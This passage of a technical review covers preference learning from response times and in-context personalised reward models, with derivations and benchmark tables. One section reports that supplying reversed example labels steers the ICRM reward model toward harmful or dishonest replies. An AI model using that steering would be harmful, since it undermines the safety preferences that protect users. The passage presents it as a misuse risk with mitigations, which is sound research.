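The benefit is easy to calculate for the earlier one-feature example. With $M$ single choices, adding their times lowers the standard error of the best estimate of $\theta$ from $2\cosh(\theta/2)/\sqrt M$ to about $\sqrt{2\theta/\tanh(\theta/2)}/\sqrt M$. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires roughly this many comparisons:

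| θ | Labels only | Labels and times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 230 | 33 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 48 |

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version of this for linear rewards. As $\theta$ grows, the variance of the estimate from labels alone grows exponentially, while the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only linearly. Response times therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed, but by very few when preferences are weak. The calculation also assumes that response time includes only deliberation.

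### Choices between food gambles

Sun and colleagues' only test with real people uses data that Smith and Krajbich published in 2018. The 42 participants first rated foods on a scale from −10 to 10. Each then chose between two gambles 60 to 200 times, where each gamble gave the participant one of two foods at random. The five features of a gamble are the participant's ratings of its two foods, the squares of those ratings, and the product of the two ratings.

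Sun and colleagues grouped a few participants together as a new type of person and trained GPT-2 on the others. They varied the number of demonstrations $M$ at test time:

| | M = 4 | M = 8 | M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, familiar people | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Labels only, new people | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| With response times, familiar people | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| With response times, new people | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

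With 16 demonstrations, response times raised accuracy on new people by 7.4 percentage points and cut the accuracy gap between new and familiar people from 4.4 points to 0.5. With 4 demonstrations, response times raised accuracy on new people by 2.4 points and didn't narrow the gap.

These features already contain much of what needs to be inferred. A rule that always picks the gamble with the higher total rating needs no demonstrations, and the demonstrations mainly have to show the person's attitude to risk. Accuracy rises with $M$, so GPT-2 learns something from the demonstrations, but Sun and colleagues don't report the accuracy of this rule or of logistic regression for comparison. The new group is also small, so a gain of a few points could depend on who happened to be in it.

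It's also unclear how the theory applies here. Participants rated the foods differently, so their difference features differ even when they face the same foods, and there are no natural groups of $K$ annotators to average over. The paper doesn't explain how the averages were formed for these data. As in the simulations, it reports only accuracies.

### One user instead of K annotators

The term $1/K$ in Corollary 1 doesn't shrink when a person supplies more demonstrations. A chatbot user who answers each question once has $K = 1$. Increasing $K$ by asking several similar people would require knowing who is similar, which is what the model was supposed to infer.

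Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combined choices and response times to learn a linear reward while an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about. According to Sawarni and colleagues, this method needed less data than methods based on choices alone, but its guarantee covered the case where one fixed query is answered more and more times. Sun and colleagues replace one person's repeated answers with answers from $K$ like-minded people.

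With $K = 1$ the layer averages the individual ratios $z/t$, and the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. A few very quick choices produce very large values. Under the drift-diffusion model the exact average of $z/t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[z/t] = 4\sinh(v/2)\int_{v/2}^{\infty}\frac{w}{\cosh w}\,dw,$$

which is 3.57 at $v = 1$, where the theory needs 2, and 11.7 at $v = 4$, where it needs 8.

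In the one-feature example, the layer would therefore predict that a person with $\theta = 1$ picks the more detailed reply with probability 0.86 instead of 0.73. For $\theta = 4$, it would predict 0.997 instead of 0.982. More demonstrations would bring its predictions closer to these inflated values, so the asymptotic bias recurs, this time as overconfidence. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Ten annotators per pair would reduce the overstatement of $v$ to roughly 4 to 7%.

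Better ways to use single answers exist. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, propose a quadratic loss that needs no repeated queries. With linear rewards and the boundaries used here, its minimum is

$$\hat\theta = \tfrac12\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^M t_l\,\tilde\phi_l\tilde\phi_l^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\hat\mu.$$

The formula uses the preference moment $\hat\mu$ again, and response times affect only the matrix. It is equivalent to a least-squares fit to the ratios $z/t$ that gives slow choices more weight, which removes the bias caused by quick choices. One layer with a fixed readout matrix can't compute this, because the formula's matrix depends on the new person's response times. A deeper transformer might be able to, since transformers can learn ordinary least squares in context.

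Another fix for the single layer would be to use the weight $w(t)$ derived in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), which makes the average of $z\,w(t)$ exactly $v$ for any $v$. For quick choices, $w(t)$ is close to $1/(2t) - 2$, so it subtracts almost exactly the excess that makes $z/t$ too large. If the layer received $z\,w(t)$ instead of the averaged ratio, the argument for $U = \Sigma^{-1}$ would hold with $K = 1$. Sun and colleagues tried neither approach.

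Sawarni and colleagues also need only one answer per pair. They first estimate the average time $\hat t$ for each pair and a rough reward difference $\hat r$, then fit the final reward difference $r$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(z - (t-\hat t)\,\hat r - r\,\hat t\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

in units where the boundaries are at $\pm1$. If $\hat t$ is too high by some amount $\delta$, the middle term changes by $+\delta\hat r$ and the last by $-\delta r$. The two changes nearly cancel when $\hat r$ is roughly right, so mistakes in the estimated times do little damage.

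### Reading, caution and distraction

A real response time includes more than weighing the options. People have to perceive or read them first and press a button afterwards, which psychologists call non-decision time. Sun and colleagues leave it out of their model. If it adds a constant $t_0$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{t_0 + \tanh(v/2)/(2v)},$$

which can never exceed $1/t_0$. The ceiling that made the label-only layer fail has returned.

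Suppose the reading time is $t_0 = 0.1$, a little less than half the time an undecided person deliberates. Half the ratio, which should equal $v$, is then 0.70 for $v = 1$ and 2.19 for $v = 4$. If reading takes four times as long as an undecided person's deliberation, the values are 0.19 and 0.43. The second is 2.3 times the first, when it should be four times as large. The average label alone already gives a factor of 2.1, so response times add almost no information in this case.

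If the delay were constant, one could measure it and subtract it. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. A person who needs a minute to read two long replies will look nearly indifferent however strongly she prefers one of them. If the pairs that differ most in detail are also the longest, the model will underestimate how much she cares about detail.

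Sawarni and colleagues claim that their loss is insensitive to errors in the assumed delay, but the proof appears to be mistaken. The cancellation described above works when the estimate $\hat t$ is wrong and the recorded times are right, but an error $\delta$ in the delay shifts both the estimate and the recorded times. The middle term then averages to zero, and the fitted reward difference is the true one multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[t]/(\mathbb{E}[t]+\delta)$. For small errors, doubling the error in the delay roughly doubles the error in the fitted reward difference.

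People also differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. Sun and colleagues place everybody's boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$ and say that $\theta$ can absorb any other value. That works for the choices but not for the response times. A cautious user might have boundaries twice as far apart and still choose as consistently as someone with $v = 4$. Her average label is then 0.964, but she takes four times as long, so half the ratio is 1 instead of 4. The layer gives her preferred option a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.98. It still picks the right option, because her caution shrinks all her estimates by the same factor.

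With enough data, one can correct for caution, which the decision boundary represents. Echenique and colleagues (2025) point out that logistic regression on the choices estimates the weights multiplied by the boundary, while their framework's loss estimates the weights divided by it. Together, the two estimates determine both the weights and the boundary. A transformer could in principle learn the same correction if its training population varied in caution.

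Distraction distorts averages most. If one of ten annotators with $v = 4$ answers the phone and takes 2 units of time while the others take the usual 0.12, the averaged ratio falls from 8 to about 3. When a single user's choice is interrupted, its ratio is just close to zero. A careless click does more harm, because a click after 0.01 units has a ratio of $\pm100$, which outweighs eight typical choices at $v = 4$.

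### Evidence from other studies

Several other studies have tested response times as a source of information about preferences, all by fitting an estimator or a reward model to the data. None tests whether a transformer with fixed weights can use response times in its input.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times. In one experiment they used small random neural networks as the true rewards and drew 2,000 pairs, varying the distance to the boundary. When that distance was 0.5, the mean squared error of the learned reward was 13.1 with labels alone and 9.3 with response times. At 2.5, where choices are far more consistent, the error was 20.2 with labels alone and 10.1 with response times. Response times improved decisions less than they improved the estimated preference strengths, as one would expect. Their measure of regret, the reward lost by picking the wrong option,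 fell by only 15 to 18%, from 0.298 to 0.254 and from 0.376 to 0.309.

They also took prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of preferences between generated pictures, and again found that using response times reduced both error and regret. They simulated the choices and response times by applying a drift-diffusion model to the scores of an existing reward model. These experiments show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

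Real response times have proved useful when the options are short and simple. Amasino and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The 2025 framework paper by Echenique and colleagues uses these data to fit a separate model to each participant, with 100 choices for training and 40 for testing. The average error rate was 6%, and the model trained with response times predicted choices better than the model trained on choices alone. It also implied that people were more patient than the cho-only model did. Of these studies, this is the closest to the problem of a single new user, although 100 choices is far more than the 4 to 16 in the food experiment.

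The 2026 study by Echenique and colleagues uses the same payment data, but to estimate the average preferences of an anonymous crowd in which each person might contribute a single choice. In its simulations, the error of a pooled Bradley-Terry fit leveled off above zero, while the error of the estimate that used response times kept shrinking.

The researchers compared the direction of each estimate from the real data with the average of the 98 participants' individual weights. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The estimates were therefore off by about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees, a modest difference. The researchers had computed the individual weights from choices alone, so the benchmark relies on the assumption that choices are enough once one knows who made them, as does the in-context approach.

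The evidence for longer texts is negative. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids most assumptions about timing. It compares choices only within a group, such as those by the same annotator, and trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to the quicker ones. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, it needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. A regression on the raw times, which ignored the differences in speed, did worse than using labels alone.

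Kaufmann and colleagues then tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four judgments per pair. The times still weren't a useful signal, even when the researchers ranked each annotator's choices by response time and also grouped texts of similar length. They suspect the annotation procedure is the reason, because the recorded times also included rating the strength of each preference, judging several categories and justifying the answers.

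Agreement among the four annotators worked much better than response times, which did not help. This is the only dataset here with both real texts and real response times. Using agreement as the measure of preference strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points and matched the baseline's final score there with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is an average of choices, the same information that Sun and colleagues supply alongside response times.

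Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a version on random rankings instead of real measurements of preference strength, a kind of control that Sun and colleagues' experiments lack. This version still beat the standard baseline on MultiPref's own test set, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting, though the advantage didn't carry over to RewardBench 2. An improvement on the food data could likewise come from the changed training objective rather than from the response times.

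## Tests on language reward models that read preference examples

A language model reads the replies themselves, so nobody has to supply a list of features. Unlike the networks in the simulations, it has also learned from earlier training to tell harmful replies from harmless ones and correct answers from wrong ones. A few examples may therefore be enough to indicate which familiar standard to apply. Tests on benchmark datasets support this, even when the examples favour harmful replies. The evidence about individual people is weaker, and a real user's past choices typically raise accuracy by only a few percentage points.

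### How ICRM scores a pair

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train language models to read preference demonstrations with a method they call variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM). To compare replies A and B, the model works as follows:

1. The prompt lists $N$ examples, each consisting of a question, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, with no instruction about how to use them.
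2. A new question follows, with one reply. The model processes A and B separately, after the same examples.
3. For each reply it outputs two numbers, a utility $u$ and a confidence $c$.
4. The utilities give the probability that B is the better reply, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the confidences add up to a concentration $\nu$:

$$p = \sigma(u_B - u_A), \qquad \nu = \log(1+e^{c_A}) + \log(1+e^{c_B}) + 1.$$

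5. Together, $p$ and $\nu$ define a Beta distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(p\nu, (1-p)\nu)$, over the unknown preference probability. Its mean is $p$, and a larger $\nu$ makes it narrower.

The model may output $p = 0.5$ either because people are evenly split on this pair or because the examples give no hint of which reply they prefer. The probability alone does not distinguish these cases, but $\nu$ should be large when people are evenly split and small when evidence is lacking.

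Write $\pi$ for the unknown preference probability. When the recorded choice is B, the training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi] + \lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Beta}(p\nu,(1-p)\nu)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\bigr).$$

The first term falls as the distribution moves towards the recorded choice. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which pulls the distribution towards $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, the uniform distribution. Hong and colleagues normally set $\lambda_N = \lambda/N$, so the penalty weakens as the prompt gets longer.

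The tests used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a public collection of preference data with 1 to 16 examples per prompt. Training relied on the assumption that each dataset reflects one consistent preference, so the training tasks are samples from datasets rather than people with different tastes.

### What the penalty does to the probabilities

For a single pair with a fixed label, the two terms of the loss combine into one. The loss equals $\lambda_N$ times the divergence from $\mathrm{Beta}(1 + 1/\lambda_N,\,1)$, plus a constant, so the best output is exactly that distribution. Its mean is

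$$p^* = \frac{1+1/\lambda_N}{2+1/\lambda_N}.$$

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees B win $k$ times has the posterior $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k, 1)$. With $\lambda_N = 1$, the loss therefore counts the label once, and $p^* = 2/3$. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, it counts the label ten times, which gives $\mathrm{Beta}(11,1)$ and $p^* = 11/12 \approx 0.92$. With a penalty of $0.1/N$, it counts the label $10N$ times, so the optimum is 0.976 with 4 examples and 0.994 with 16, and approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

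Hong and colleagues intend this shrinkage to stop the reward model from becoming overconfident, because ordinary Bradley-Terry training keeps pushing the probability of the chosen reply towards 1.

Their theorem doesn't cover noisy choices, but the same argument does. If B wins a fraction $f$ of the time among cases that look identical to the model, the best output has mean

$$p^* = \tfrac12 + \frac{f - \tfrac12}{1+2\lambda_N}.$$

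With a fixed penalty of 0.1, a reply that people choose 88% of the time gets a probability of 0.82. This asymptotic bias comes from the loss, whereas the bias in linear attention comes from the architecture. The network could output $f$, but a different number minimises the loss. The penalty shrinks every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, so it never changes which reply gets the higher probability, and a developer can undo it with simple arithmetic.

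The calculation also suggests that the confidence scores may not reflect how informative the examples are. At the optimum, the concentration is $\nu = 2 + 1/\lambda_N$, whatever the value of $f$. With the usual penalty it is $2 + 10N$, which depends only on the number of examples in the prompt, so sixteen irrelevant examples would produce the same $\nu$ as sixteen informative ones. A trained network may depart from this optimum, but the loss does not encourage $\nu$ to track the quality of the evidence.

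### Accuracy with 1 to 64 examples

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher in four domains. Hong and colleagues drew the examples from the same domain as the query and repeated each test with four random seeds. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B trained with ICRM, together with a fixed Bradley-Terry reward model and an ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B used as a judge:

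| | Chat | Safety | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 example | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| ICRM, 8 examples | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| ICRM, 64 examples | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, no examples | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Language model as judge, no examples | 69.2 | 90.9 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 |

With 64 examples, ICRM's average score is only about level with those of models that read no examples. Its lead of 0.5 to 0.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation over seeds of 1.0. With one example, the standard deviation is 3.5 for the average score, 12.6 for chat and 15.4 for safety, so a single example can badly mislead the model.

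Chat accounts for more than half of the total gain. Accuracy rises by only 5.2 points on code and 4.1 on maths, which may be because the hard part of those tasks is finding the mistake in a program or proof. Examples can show the model that correctness matters, but they can't make it better at checking for it.

The improvement requires training with examples in the prompt. When Hong and colleagues added the same 64 examples to the fixed Bradley-Terry model's prompt, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8%. A second fixed model's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.9%.

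### Reversed and mixed labels

RM-Bench judges replies by standards that most reward models already apply, so reading examples can add little. Reversing the labels better tests whether a model uses the examples. Hong and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in examples from two datasets about safe and honest replies, then scored ICRM against the reversed labels. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples, reaching up to 89%. A reward model that doesn't read examples and is 89% accurate on the original labels would score 11% on the reversed ones.

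The model therefore uses the labels and doesn't just treat the examples as extra text, so whoever supplies them can make the model favour harmful or dishonest replies. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to such examples, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters active whatever preference the model infers. These filters deliberately limit personalisation, because the model cannot distinguish an attacker's examples from the sincere choices of a user with harmful tastes.

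In a third test, they reversed only a fraction $r$ of the labels and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed standard on new pairs about moral dilemmas. They count a model as perfectly calibrated if it does so on a fraction $r$ of the pairs. ICRM's average gap from $r$ was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. The language-model judge had a larger gap at every prompt length.

This measure uses the share of pairs on which the model makes a certain choice, not its predicted probabilities, so it is not calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a person follows the normal standard 70% of the time and the opposite one, at random, 30% of the time. A perfect predictor would give the normally better reply a probability of 0.7 on every pair, and would therefore pick it every time. Averaged over the eleven values of $r$ from 0 to 1, this predictor's error on the measure would be 0.18, more than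 twice ICRM's. The test shows that ICRM's choices change gradually with the mixture of labels, but to learn whether its probabilities are right, one would have to compare $p$ itself with the true probability, which is 0.7 in this example.

The same measure appears in an experiment that removes parts of the training method, this time on safety data:

| Training method | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
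|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss with examples in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a fixed penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with a penalty that shrinks with $N$ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A model that chose at random, ignoring the labels, would score 0.27. Plain in-context Bradley-Terry training barely improves on that, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and letting the penalty shrink helps only with longer prompts.

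The theory above doesn't explain this result. The penalty doesn't change any choice at the optimum, and the test counts only choices, so the penalty must affect what the network learns during its brief 512-step training. Without the penalty, the network may learn to predict the preferences in the training pairs with near certainty from the replies alone, and the examples would then improve its predictions little. Hong and colleagues don't test this explanation or report how much the results vary between training runs.

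### Selecting a known criterion or learning a new one

The examples in these experiments come from one section of a benchmark and reflect a criterion that many annotators share, such as harmlessness, so none of the experiments involves an individual's reward function.

A reversed criterion isn't new to the model either. If a network already represents how harmful a reply is, the examples only have to determine the sign of one weight, and in principle one clear example is enough. Another of their tests also uses familiar standards, and the examples adjust the balance between them. It mixes examples in which the model should answer a harmless request with examples in which it should refuse a harmful one. More examples of answering raised accuracy on the harmless requests and lowered it on the harmful ones.

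Their mathematics experiment may be another case of selection. They gave ICRM eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used its scores to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training raised that model's score on a standard set of 500 problems from 37.2% to 53.8%. The model reached 50.4% when the reward came from a program that checks the final answer, and 51.4% when it came from a fixed Bradley-Terry model. The eight pairs may have led the reward model to reward correctness over, say, a clear layout, but they can't have taught it mathematics.

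Learning a new criterion would be harder, and none of ICRM's tests requires it. For example, a user might like replies in which every paragraph is shorter than the one before. The model would have to discover this feature and then estimate its weight, even though many other features would explain the same few choices equally well. In terms of linear rewards, selecting a criterion means estimating a few entries of $\theta$ over features the model already has, while learning a new one also means constructing part of $\phi$.

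*APM* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Its benchmark uses a random function to link users' attributes to the styles they prefer. Age, for example, has no stable connection to formality, so a model can't assume that an older user wants formal replies and has to infer the preference from earlier conversations. But the styles still involve familiar features such as tone, length and formality.

In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models received a direct description of a user's values and preferred style, so they didn't have to infer these. Their accuracy improved, but the best setting remained more than 25% below the ideal level. Errors that reward models make after reading a few examples may therefore come from applying a preference as well as from inferring it.

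### Training on many simulated users

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) again treats each person as a task. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts several of a user's choices in the prompt and trains a language model on that user's other choices, using direct preference optimisation or a close variant. The same model can then write replies for the user or serve as a reward model through the probabilities it assigns.

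Singh and colleagues' preferred training loss pushes the difference in log-probability between the two replies (measured against the model before this training) towards a fixed target. When choices are noisy, the difference that minimizes this loss is the target multiplied by the average label, not the log-odds, so putting it through a logistic function would give wrong probabilities. They report only win rates and accuracies, which such an error in scale doesn't affect.

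No large dataset of real users was suitable, so the researchers had language models generate over a million choices by simulated users with written descriptions. Many descriptions were too vague at first. If one didn't mention diet, the simulated user might choose vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, a language model picked an answer at random and added it to the description. This cut the average entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. That is roughly equivalent to picking the favoured reply 97% of the time instead of 66%, which is probably more consistent than real people are.

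The largest test had 1,500 simulated users. A language model that knew each user's description compared the personalised replies with those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Share of comparisons won, % |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2 |
| Training on everyone's choices pooled, no examples | 72.4 |
| Few-shot preference optimisation, 1 example | 65.7 |
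| Few-shot preference optimisation, 4 examples | 72.1 |
| Few-shot preference optimisation, 8 examples | 82.6 |
| As above, but describing the user before replying | 90.3 |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9 |

With four examples, the personalised model did no better than a pooled model given no information about the user, but with eight it did better. Singh and colleagues point out that $N$ binary choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ users. Eight choices can therefore distinguish at most 256 of the 1,500 users in this test, so the model can't identify each user exactly and has to rely on preferences that many users share.

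When the model first wrote a description of the user, it did almost as well as when it was given the true description. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to recovering the reward function itself, although as a written description rather than as weights. But the simulated choices were generated from written descriptions, so a description is bound to summarise them well.

### Tests with real people

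*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate such methods on users simulated by language models. Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people. Each participant chose between replies to nine questions, then compared personalised replies with unpersonalised ones on 11 more. They preferred the personalised reply in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model, and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on the same data without personalisation.

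The study did not isolate the effect of the nine choices. On simulated users, a model with pooled preference training alone beat the original model 72.4% of the time, so a win rate of 68.2% could come entirely from the model writing replies that people in general prefer. Giving the model another participant's choices would have been a simple control.

Singh and colleagues also report a far larger gain on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies. Their method predicted the choices of held-out users with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This is the strongest result for real users in these studies, but they describe it in a single appendix paragraph that omits the number of examples and how they divided each user's data.

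That division matters because PRISM participants rated four replies to the same message, which gives up to six pairs. If the prompt shows that a user preferred A to B and B to C, the model can predict that she preferred A to C without inferring anything about her tastes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a study of updating weights for each user, is more explicit about separating new users from familiar ones and each user's training pairs from test pairs.

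Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, found much smaller gains on the same dataset. They built a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. Accuracy near 50% is therefore to be expected from a model that ignores the user. They then showed Llama models a selection of a new user's past choices, along with the model's own reasoning about those choices:

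| Model | PRISM, no history | PRISM, past choices | Chatbot Arena, no history | Chatbot Arena, past choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 57.8% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

Only the largest model gained more than about two points. The reported margins of error are about 1.2 points on PRISM and 4 points on Chatbot Arena, where the test set has only 89 users, so the 3.4-point gain on PRISM is more reliable than the gain on Chatbot Arena. Smaller models can do as well after suitable training. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 58.3% on PRISM with variational preference learning, which compresses a user's choices into a vector and conditions the reward model on it.

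A written description of the user had worked well for simulated people, but it didn't help the 70-billion-parameter model on PRISM. The model scored 53.8% with a description alone, slightly below its score with no information about the user. Demographic details didn't help either.

Newer and stronger models don't clearly do better. In *CIDER* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted people's decisions about disclosing private information with 63.6 to 65.4% accuracy after one past example, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 61.4 and 65.8%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given stored memories about the user instead of past choices and predicted 58.1% of the user's preferences, while always guessing the more common answer would have given 55.0%. Compared with the users, the automatic judges in that study also more often favoured replies that used the memories.

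These accuracies depend heavily on which comparisons the researchers kept. *PerSPL* (2026) reports that a recent general-purpose reward model, given no information about the user, correctly predicted 76.9% of the choices of 19 unseen Chatbot Arena users. Ryan and colleagues used different pairs, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, when examples improve a weak judge's accuracy by five points, the gain may come only from information about what most people like, which a strong reward model has already learned.

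He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected data for this problem. Thirty-two trained annotators compared replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third answer. Four language models then read one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and predicted others. Accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher than without examples, but that is the best result among many combinations of model, prompt length and type of data.

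The biggest gains came when the examples included the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices. In an explanation, an annotator can name the feature that mattered, which a label alone doesn't show. Predictions often got worse when the examples included logs of what annotators looked at, in what order, and for how long. This is consistent with the disappointing results for response times on long texts.

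He and colleagues found that annotators who often answered "neutral" or often disagreed with the consensus were the hardest to predict. The first group may be hard to predict partly because the researchers, where possible, showed the model equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral judgments, which hides how often a person answers "neutral". The difficulty with dissenters is a bigger problem for personalisation, because a pooled reward model already serves people who agree with the majority.

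## Comparisons with methods that update weights for each user

In-context inference depends on a network with fixed weights interpreting a person's choices correctly. A system could instead use those choices to update a few of the weights. On simulated users with sharply different tastes, this raised accuracy by up to 23 percentage points over a model given the same four choices in its prompt. On choices made by real people, the gain was closer to one point.

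### How P-TTT stores choices in the weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). Test-time training means changing part of a network while it is in use, and researchers call the part that changes the fast weights. In P-TTT these are the output matrices $W$ of the feed-forward networks in every sixth layer. The network also has a reward head, a vector $v_r$ that converts its final representation of a reply into a score. Each of the user's choices changes $W$ as follows:

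1. The network reads the chosen and the rejected reply separately. At the last token (word or word fragment) of each, it records the numbers about to enter $W$, which serve as features of the reply, $k^+$ and $k^-$.
2. One gradient step lowers the loss $-v^\top W(k^+ - k^-)$, where $v$ is a trained linear transformation of $v_r$. The step has a closed form, $W \leftarrow W + \eta\,v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$, so it needs no backpropagation.
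3. After the last choice, the system drops the examples from the input and scores new replies with the changed $W$, which it applies only at the last token.

For the next user, $W$ returns to its shared starting value. All other weights stay fixed during use. Before deployment, training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the whole network so that it predicts a user's other choices well after such an update.

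The result is a familiar formula. Take a single block whose output goes straight to the reward head, the case that Wang and colleagues analyse, and write $\tilde k$ for the features of B minus those of A. After $m$ choices, the log-odds of picking B in a query are

$$\text{shared score} + \eta\,(v_r^\top v)\,m\,\hat\mu^\top\tilde k_q, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac1m\sum_{l=1}^m z_l\,\tilde k_l.$$

This $\hat\mu$ is the preference moment, computed from learned features, and the readout matrix is a multiple of the identity. P-TTT therefore adds the output of a linear-attention layer to a score that is the same for every user. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a broad class of test-time training methods can be rewritten as learned linear attention.

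Unlike the layer that Sun and colleagues study, P-TTT adds up the examples instead of averaging them. Adding makes sense for deciding which of a few known types a user belongs to, because each further consistent choice is more evidence, but it works badly for measuring the strength of a preference. A user who picks the more detailed reply in 6 of 8 similar pairs gets the same correction as one who picks it in 4 of 4. With 64 consistent examples, the correction would be 16 times as large as with 4, and the probabilities would approach 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues tested only four examples per user, so their experiments don't show whether this happens in practice.

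### Accuracy after four choices

The three test datasets contain simulated users. UF-P-2 has two, one who always prefers the reply rated more helpful and one who prefers the reply rated more honest. UF-P-4 adds a user who cares about following instructions and another who cares about truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's reward is a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three training runs where the first four rows are concerned:

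| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no examples | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| Examples in the prompt, fixed weights | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |
| P-TTT, examples still visible to attention | 75.84 | 64.06 | 61.10 |

With Llama 3.2 1B, P-TTT beat the in-context model by 22.6, 4.5 and 6.5 points. Keeping the examples visible to attention changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the fast weights already held nearly everything the network could use from them.

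Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model for three steps on each user's four choices. They report only how long this took, so it remains unclear whether P-TTT is more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

These results give little evidence about performance on new users. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have the same users in training and testing, and only the questions change. PersonalLLM's test set includes 20 new users alongside the 100 from training, but the paper reports a single accuracy for both groups combined.

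### Why the in-context model did so badly

The comparison is fair in some respects. All methods used the same two base models and the same data. The labels follow fixed rules, so noise in human judgments can't explain the gap. A lack of information in the examples can't explain it either, since P-TTT received the same four.

The in-context model overfitted, reaching 97% accuracy on its UF-P-2 training pairs but only 53% on new ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on shortcuts such as which questions appeared in the examples. Each prompt contained four examples from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million combinations, so nearly every training prompt had a unique set. A network can memorise the right answer for each set without using the labels. Drawing new examples each time a training pair was repeated would make this harder, but they report no such test.

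A test with reversed labels supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some examples, keeping only cases in which the swap should reverse the user's preference on the query. The in-context model changed 14% of its previously correct predictions, while P-TTT changed 78%. Telling the in-context model to pay attention to the labels raised the share it changed from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

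The formula above gives P-TTT an advantage here. An example affects the prediction only through its label multiplied by a difference in features, so reversing every label exactly reverses the correction. In a prompt, the labels are a few words among long replies, and the network must learn during training to use them.

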